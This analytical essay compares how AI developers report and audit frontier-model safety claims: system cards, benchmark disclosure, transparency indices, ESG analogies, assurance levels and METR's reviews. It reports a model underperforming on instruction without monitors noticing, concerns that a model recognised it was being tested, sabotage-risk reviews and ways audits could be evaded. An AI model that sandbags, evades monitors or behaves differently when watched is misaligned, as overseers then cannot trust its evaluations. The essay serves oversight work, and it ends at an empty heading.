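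The versions available to most customers differ again. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders. Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A company choosing a product should compare the models with these safeguards on, while an official worried about model theft should compare them with the safeguards off.

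### Twice as fast at what?

Anthropic's measure of AI research counts an acceleration only if it is sustained and caused by AI. This excludes a single good month or a speedup from hiring more researchers. The measure refers to the pace of development, not to how much each employee gets done.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a different measure. It rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. The sign of that would be either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

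A company could pass Anthropic's twofold mark and still be far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. The starting points may differ too, since Anthropic's summary doesn't include its baseline period. There is also no way to convert "an assistant for every researcher" into a multiple of the pace of development.

Both companies have also published looser measures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made its staff four times as productive on average. It also cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. A reader can't tell from a productivity figure and an anecdote which company relies more on AI.

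Even Anthropic's two numbers measure different things. Suppose a research project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and the waiting takes as long as before, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its original time, so it moves only 1.6 times as fast. A fourfold gain in productivity can therefore make development less than twice as fast.

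METR asked a vaguer question: whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the model was being developed. Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its conclusion, which is weaker than saying an outside party confirmed the twofold figure. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate concerns a later internal model, so it doesn't refute the claim about Opus 5.5. But because the central estimate is so close to 2 and the range is so wide, measurement error could affect whether a company appears to be above or below the threshold.

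Charnock and colleagues say developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. They suggest disclosing, for example, how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Two companies could report those figures in the same units, although neither figure measures speed.

### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

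Developers often test several versions of a model. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, because a model that refuses to take part reveals little about what it could do. For other tests of how the model behaves as an agent, Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it uses in production. METR received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. If one developer reports a score from a helpful-only variant and another reports a score from the model it sells, the first model may look more dangerous only because it refuses less.

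A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra may not do this unprompted. Still, the finding makes a low score on a dangerous task harder to interpret, and giving the model more attempts wouldn't help if it underperformed every time.

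OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. On 22 September, after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected health-related scores in it that came from a misconfigured test, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. Readers have even less reason to compare OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's than to compare them across OpenAI's own cards.

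### Scoring the frameworks on a common scale

An outsider can at least judge both companies' safety frameworks by the same criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 developers in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria on how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs its decisions. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each developer on each criterion, so readers can check all 780 judgements.

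Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Many frameworks used the phrase "may consider" for important steps, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language limits what regulators can verify. An Illinois auditor would have the same trouble, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something.

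The frameworks also largely lacked independent oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Both checks are internal, so a developer could score well on them without any outsider confirming its test results.

The total score depends on some debatable choices. Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier proposal based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also its lead author. A weighted total also lets good governance make up for vague thresholds. The best scores in the four areas were 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%. Their plain average, 53.75%, matches the reported 54%, which suggests that each area counted for a quarter. If risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds, had counted for half and the other three had shared the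 rest equally, the 54% would have fallen to about 49%. Different weights could also change the ranking of the developers.

Stelling and colleagues' scores show only whether a commitment is present in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They also cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic changed its thresholds in August 2026. A reader can use the study to see which company had promised more in writing, but not to work out whether Astra or Opus 5.5 is more dangerous.

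### A verdict on each claim

The biological and chemical claims are not comparable because there is no shared exercise in which people with similar skills attempt the same tasks with Astra, with Opus 5.5 and with neither. Matching High to CB-1 and Critical to CB-2 gives a rough idea of what each company worries about, but it doesn't show how either model would fare under the other company's definition.

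The cyber claims support a tentative ranking of the two models but don't show how large the gap is. OpenAI says that Astra can attack many well-protected systems largely on its own, and Anthropic makes no such claim for Opus 5.5, so Astra ranks higher on the developers' own accounts. OpenAI's rating also brought burdensome restrictions on its own product, which gives it some reason not to exaggerate. The ranking is tentative because Anthropic may be using "novel" for a higher bar. A firmer comparison would need results for both models on the same targets, with the same tools and number of attempts.

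The AI research claims are not comparable because the companies have no shared definition of a speed-up. They would first have to agree on whether to measure staff output or model progress, and on which year to use as the baseline.

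## Whether fuller disclosure makes claims comparable

The summaries at the front of the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 system cards omit many of the details a reader would need to compare the two models. The easiest remedy is a rule asking developers to disclose those details, because it needs no auditors, no outside access to the models and no agreement on a common test.

Fuller disclosure sometimes makes claims comparable. Suppose one developer reports how often its model succeeds within ten attempts, while another reports how often its model succeeds on the first. If the developer that reported the ten-attempt rate also publishes its first-attempt rate, and the tests are otherwise alike, readers can compare the two models. Even when disclosure doesn't make results comparable, it can help readers see that they shouldn't compare them. For example, readers who know that two developers used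 different versions of a test won't assume that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models.

### A checklist for system cards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and turned the request for more detail into a checklist of 28 criteria for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. The criteria include reporting how many questions a test contains, which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how many times the developer ran the test and how human experts did on it.

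McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could meet every criterion by perfectly describing a weak test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers separately judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. They had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable readers might score some items differently.

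| Model | Benchmark | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported benchmark in its card | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported benchmarks in its card | 5 of 19 |

The number of applicable criteria varies because some apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human graders.

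A card that combined the best reporting on each criterion from any of the cards would at least partially pass 16 of 23 criteria and fully pass eight. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying its competitors. For a virology test that appears in all three cards, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these. No card gave an example question. Anthropic's card included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and without an example the reader couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans. (A score near 50% on 33 independent questions would also have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.)

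No card fully described its elicitation either. This omission hurts comparison the most, because scores depend so much on how hard the testers tried. No card specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The blogger thezvi made much the same complaint more than a year later about Anthropic's decision on novel weapons.

Developers may have good reasons for omitting details of elicitation, which could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive parts to an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for this. But the reader would then be relying on outside verification, not just disclosure.

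The three cards predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time. The cards' scores therefore can't show whether STREAM has changed what developers publish, or how a 2026 card would score. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, and they called for repeat assessments of newer cards.

### The virology test

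The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 got the same score as an earlier OpenAI model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Gap |
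|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so it could no longer separate the models. The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Either way, the o3 card showed no progress on a dangerous skill when the harder test showed some.

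OpenAI had disclosed the format. It could have said more about how that choice might affect the scores, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when the card came out. Readers could have learned from a fuller explanation that the test was easy, but not that o3 was 9 points ahead. Both models had scored 59%, and no formula could convert that score to 35% for one and 44% for o3, so finding the gap required running the test again.

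Comparisons between developers had the same problem. Google's card also used the single-answer format, while Anthropic's used the harder one. A reader who knew this could perhaps compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with o3, but neither with Opus 4.

A developer can disclose its methods well and still make its results harder to compare. ProtocolQA is normally a multiple-choice test, but OpenAI made it open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues praise the card for explaining this change clearly. The new version may well be a better test of what o3 can do, but even a reader who understands the change can't compare the score directly with other developers' multiple-choice scores.

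Reed and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they added human scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. On the virology test, however, the experts took the harder multiple-answer version and Gemini took the easier one. A note under the chart discloses the mismatch, so a careful reader can avoid drawing the wrong conclusion but still has no scores from the same version to compare.

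### Missing settings and conflicting scores

Three system cards are a small sample. Reuel and colleagues' survey of public results is much broader, though less detailed. Nearly all of the results it covered lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation.

The survey's standard was low. For an ordinary benchmark, it required developers to disclose only the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, it also required the harness, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. The plan and the limits were missing every time. A developer could meet the standard for ordinary benchmarks without disclosing the prompt, so even the few results that passed may be hard to repeat.

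The survey had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark, which allows a fairer comparison because the model and test are the same. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic settings filled in, and the outsiders' had 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap in reporting is worse when developers report on themselves.

That may be right, but part of the difference could come from how results reached the database. Some entries come from testing software that can log its settings automatically, while a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a system card might never have been entered. The figures cover only what the database holds, so they may somewhat understate what developers published.

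The survey's measure of documentation needs the same caution. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues look for. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card in the database. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and those without scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to reflect mainly missing cards, and a benchmark's original paper might contain much of the missing information.

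Reuel and colleagues measure disagreement by subtracting the lowest reported score from the highest and dividing by the full range of the metric. They flag anything above 5%. On the mathematics test MATH-500, for example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a spread of 14.2% of the scale.

By this measure, organisations disagreed in just over half of the 181 cases where several had reported. The survey also finds that only 7.2% of the roughly 900 model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, or about 65 pairs, had any flagged disagreement. This figure is lower presumably because, for most of those pairs, no two parties reported a score on the same metric. The higher figure is the better measure of how often reporters disagree when their scores can be compared.

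Honest reporters can disagree because they used different settings, and with so many settings missing, the reader usually can't check. Chance alone can also produce a flag. Suppose two honest testers each ask a model 200 questions drawn independently from the same large pool, and the model's true success rate is 50%. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about three times in ten. A gap that large is less likely if they use the same questions, or more of them.

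Organisations that report different scores for the same model may not have tested the same thing. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different sizes. The survey also relies on software to match the names of models, metrics and benchmarks. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that treating two different benchmarks as one could make disagreement look more common than it is.

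Dishonest reporting could produce the same flags. One developer might report a score 8 points above an outsider's because it picked its best run, and another because it used a better prompt. Disclosing the prompt would help readers tell these cases apart only if the developer also disclosed the runs it discarded.

Safety is only one of the survey's 18 categories. It does better than others on independent reporting, with the developer as the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But outsiders can only report results for tests they can access. No one else can report results for a private test like Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions unless Anthropic shares it, and developers rely on tests like these to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

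### Scoring companies on how much they publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens after release. Only five of the 100 are listed under risks, and another five cover measures to reduce them. A company can raise its score as much by publishing its water use as by publishing its risk evaluations.

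The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

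The set of companies also changed. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), four of the 13 were new and did poorly, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall roughly half as large. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to prepare the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves.

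Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the headline figures can't show how much less open the industry became. Although the changes to the index are documented in detail, readers can't convert a 2025 score into a 2024 one. That would require scoring the 2025 companies again on the old indicators.

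A company earns a point by publishing something that meets the indicator's definition, so a high score doesn't show that the company's statements are true. Two researchers score each item separately, and they agreed 89.4% of the time on whether the disclosure was sufficient, but the scoring procedure doesn't include checking published figures against the company's records. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever has it. The score isn't purely a measure of a company's disclosure habits either, since companies gained almost 10 points on average by responding to their initial scores.

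Two companies can both earn the point for a disclosure without their disclosures being comparable. IBM and Writer were the only companies to publish what their models cost to build. IBM reported a total of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer reported about $7 million to $8 million for computing and research, with no separate amount for data. Writer may have spent nothing on data or counted that cost elsewhere, so readers can't tell which company trained its model more cheaply.

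The index assessed the o3 and Claude 4 releases whose system cards Reed and colleagues examined. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and each earned three of the five points for risks. But they had reported the virology test in different formats, so disclosing similar amounts did not make their results on that test easy to compare.

IBM was the only company to publish the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk evaluation. With those files, someone else can check whether IBM's results are right, and a competitor can run the same test on its own model. Readers who can ask for only a few items should probably start with code and prompts, followed by exact test versions, numbers of attempts and results in a standard format. These would help more than a longer description of a developer's own method, which doesn't supply the missing score.

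### More disclosure and more disagreement in sustainability ratings

Fuller disclosure has a longer history in corporate sustainability reporting than in AI safety. Rating agencies use what companies publish, along with other information, to score their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for investors, but the agencies often disagree. If they disagreed mainly because they lacked information, they should agree more about companies that disclose more.

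In *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022), Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found instead that the agencies' ratings differed more for companies that disclosed more. The result held when they followed the same companies over time, and when they looked at new laws that forced some companies to disclose. The agencies also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure seemed to widen the disagreement about outcomes more.

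One rival explanation is that companies with mixed records publish more to defend themselves, and mixed records are harder to rate. Comparing each company with itself over time accounts for differences between companies that don't change, and the disclosure laws help because the companies didn't choose them. But governments may pass such laws when investors and agencies are already paying more attention to sustainability, so the laws may not fully isolate the effect of disclosure.

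When a company discloses more, its ratings may become more informative even as agencies disagree more. Agencies that know little about a company may all fall back on a similar guess, such as a low score for not disclosing. With more information, each agency can replace that guess with its own judgement.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon looked at where the disagreement comes from in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). They studied six rating agencies, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' many indicators into common categories, then split the disagreement into three parts:

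| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same topic in different ways | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different topics | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give topics different importance | 6% |

For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Both could have complete, accurate data and still give different scores. Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency with a good overall view of a company tended to score it well on individual topics. This could be because analysts let their general impression influence the individual scores, or because of how an agency organises its work. More disclosure by the company wouldn't remove either cause.

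Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between ESG ratings. For comparing AI developers, agreeing on how to measure cyberattack capability would probably help more than agreeing on how much it should count towards a total safety score. If AI resembles ESG in this respect, a developer that published its test results without a shared method of measurement would leave the largest source of disagreement in place.

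AI safety claims resemble ESG ratings only to a limited extent. An ESG rating combines dozens of topics into one judgement about a company, while a claim about a model's success rate on one kind of attack is much narrower, so differences in scope should cause less trouble. ESG agencies are also outsiders interpreting companies' conduct, whereas AI developers publish results from tests they ran on their own models. And unlike a company's past conduct, an AI test can often be repeated under new conditions, as SecureBio showed with o1 and o3.

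The ESG findings are therefore stronger evidence against open-ended demands for more disclosure than against a rule that fixes exactly what every developer must report. If all developers had to publish a virology score in SecureBio's recommended format, with the same number of attempts, there would be much less room for disagreement over measurement. Such a rule would also go well beyond disclosure, because developers that had used another format would have to run a new test.

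## Adding a third-party audit of the developer

Even if a rule fixed what every developer must report, it would rely on developers to report it honestly. A third-party audit reduces that reliance. An independent body systematically examines the developer, with access to information the public doesn't have, and states a conclusion. A law may require the audit, or a developer, customer or insurer may commission it.

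Whoever orders the audit has to specify the claim to be audited, the standard, the scope, the auditor's access, the period covered and the form of the published conclusion. If two developers' audits differ on any of these, their conclusions may differ, or match, for reasons unrelated to the models.

### The claim and the standard

An auditor can check claims about a model or about the company that developed it. To check "this model can't help make novel biological weapons", the auditor has to run tests or examine someone else's. The auditor can check "we finished every safety review before release" against checklists and meeting records. Claims about procedure are easier to verify, so a developer has some reason to put them forward. If one developer's audit covers its release reviews and another's covers weapons capability, both audits can find no problems without helping a reader compare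 the models.

The auditor also needs a standard for judging the claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. But they say no set of criteria for frontier AI is both widely accepted and detailed enough, so the company's own policy tends to become the standard by default.

Under Illinois's law, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The section of the law that the audit covers also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor could question a misleading risk claim as well as a missed procedure. But the section doesn't set a threshold or require the auditor to judge one.

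Suppose developers C and D have identical models, each with a 10% chance of completing any given cyberattack task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Add safeguards if the model completes over half the tasks within ten attempts | Add safeguards if the model completes over half the tasks on the first attempt |
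| Expected score on the promised test | 65% | 10% |
| What the company does | Adds safeguards | Releases the model without them |
| Auditor's conclusion | Substantially complied | Substantially complied |

Both auditors are right. A reader who saw only the conclusions might think that the two products were equally safe, although C's has safeguards that D's lacks.

Now suppose C adds its safeguards two weeks after release. C's auditor reports a material deviation, while D keeps its clean conclusion, so C looks worse even though it made the stricter promise. C could avoid this next time by weakening its promise, because the Act allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

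The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. This assessment could be more useful for comparing developers, since every company needs someone with the power to stop a release. But the Act doesn't define internal controls, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, so auditors may examine different things.

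Anyone commissioning audits of both C and D could ask whether each company kept its promise and how its model did against a common threshold on a common test. With ten attempts allowed, both models would score about 65%, and the reader would see that only C had responded. Checking the promise would still be useful, because a company that ignores its own framework may also ignore a common one.

### Model, product or whole company

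Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, products, computing hardware and decision-making. A narrower audit can be accurate and still mislead. It may cover the flagship product but miss a riskier model running inside the company. The developer may have changed a filter or connected the model to a new tool since the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when other software splits the work into steps. Safeguards on the public product also give little protection if thieves can copy the model from the company's servers and run it without them.

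These are good reasons not to treat a model audit as a judgment of the company, but a wider scope can make two audits harder to compare. An auditor who examines 20 models, the data centres and the staff's decisions is more likely to find faults than one who examines a single product, so the company that agreed to the wider audit may get the longer list of faults. A judgment of a whole company also combines many topics, as an ESG rating does, and two auditors may measure or weigh them differently.

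A reader who wants to rank two models would do better with two audits of the same narrow scope, each covering the version customers use. A government deciding whether to trust a company with dangerous technology needs a wider audit of the company. That wider audit could serve both readers if auditors reported on each part of the company separately.

### Four levels of assurance

Access determines how much the auditor has to take on trust. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Brundage and colleagues use these distinctions in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the access at the level below.

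| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Obvious gaps between policies and documents, but no deliberate concealment |
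| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs, but not tampered monitoring or collusion |
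| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Very little, mainly that well-studied cryptography holds | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but not wholly new ways to evade checks |

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers get, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss problems of these kinds unless they were glaring. A clean conclusion is therefore stronger evidence at AAL-2 than at AAL-1, and readers need to know the level to interpret it.

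Faults are harder to interpret. If C has an AAL-2 audit that finds three faults and D has an AAL-1 audit that finds none, C may still be the safer company, because D's less thorough audit may have missed faults. Even two audits at the same level may use different tests, because the levels only set how much access and effort an audit involves.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with significant investment, but they were unsure of both dates.

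One obstacle to the higher levels is that an auditor can't easily show that nothing is missing, and small omissions can matter a lot. It takes little effort to switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could track how a company uses its computing power, so that a large hidden training run would show up as computing power that isn't accounted for. They could also pay rewards to whistleblowers.

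Secrecy also makes audits harder, because the records that would reassure an outsider are often the ones a company most needs to protect. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but the method isn't yet efficient enough to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' information, though only on small systems outside production.

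The auditor would also have to keep watching, because a company can change a model's settings almost instantly. Monitoring equipment could raise an alarm when that happens, but Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fool such equipment before anyone relies on it.

### When the audit expires and what it concludes

An audit of a model can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review how a company is run once or twice a year, check again after each major release or incident, and monitor a model's behaviour and settings continuously. A conclusion would lapse when a fact it depended on changed.

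Illinois requires an audit every year but doesn't specify which months the audit must cover. Companies that become large developers at different times may start their audits at different times too. Two reports published in the same week could therefore cover different periods, and one might describe a model that its developer has already replaced. A common audit period, or a check triggered by each release, would help readers compare the reports.

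Audit conclusions also differ in what they cover. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In their AAL-2 example, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A reader can't use these conclusions to rank two models, because one is about what testers failed to find and the other is about whether a company did what it said.

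Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report that describes the audit's methods, which should make differences between audits easier to spot.

Even then, a clean report may not show how many problems the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have the chance to fix problems before publication, so one company might receive a clean report after fixing ten problems and another after fixing none. Readers would learn more if auditors listed the problems that were fixed as well as those that remained.

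Auditors may also disagree when they see the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often that happens, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If auditors often disagreed about the same company, a difference between two companies' audits would be much weaker evidence that the companies themselves differ. Auditors can limit their discretion by writing down the question, the measure and the pass mark before they see any results. If C's and D's auditors adopted the same written plan, they would also remove one source of difference between the companies' audit results.

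### METR's reviews and government testing

The closest thing to a record of AI audits comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Anthropic argues in these reports that particular risks from its models are low. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model covertly undermines the people it works for. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

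PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* reports that METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. The first version was dated 11 February 2026, and METR published its reviews about a month later. According to PulseAugur's summary, which a language model wrote, METR was concerned that Opus 4.6 might have realised it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence that it behaves well. METR appears to have accepted the conclusion that the sabotage risk is low while doubting some of the evidence for it.

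METR was more critical of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says of Anthropic's February report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR updated the review to account for changes, but its verdict remained negative.

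That review shows that one of Anthropic's claims rests on weak evidence, but readers can't tell from it whether a competitor's claim is any stronger, because METR can't find weaknesses in reasoning that a company never submits to it. These reviews are therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's claim than for ranking Anthropic against its competitors.

In the spring of 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The project covered the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's account. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had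 no editorial control.

Using one assessor for four companies removes the differences between assessors and makes it easier to compare the companies directly, which Brundage and colleagues see as a benefit of auditing. But if one company approved the release of more evidence than another, readers of the public report would still see more evidence about that company, and the private reports wouldn't help them.

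Governments have also tested models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. In some projects, the institutes had more than black-box access and could also see a model's written reasoning and internal documents. Outside testing is usually done under confidential contracts, so the public rarely learns how long testers had or what they were free to publish. The fixes made the products safer, but a reader comparing two models can't tell how much of the difference in safety came from government testing.

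### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators" could watch training, talk to staff and examine how a company builds and releases its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay and already does business with. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

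METR's arrangement is further along. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR doesn't need prior approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

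These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its earlier check of Claude Opus 5.5, when it got ten business days and Anthropic could edit its summary. They also followed a dispute. Earlier that week, according to NDTV, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

METR's access now resembles AAL-3 in breadth, but METR cannot examine the model's architecture, while AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine any system or decision. In mid-October, the arrangement was still too new to have changed any of Anthropic's published claims.

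Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

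The approval rule in the lowest tier could bias what readers see. If a company can block critical reviews, a run of favourable ones may only show which reviews it allowed. Comparing companies is harder still, because a reader would need evaluators with similar access and freedom to publish at each one. OpenAI has made the same general promise as Anthropic, but NDTV names no evaluator working inside OpenAI.

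### What watching a model can't prove

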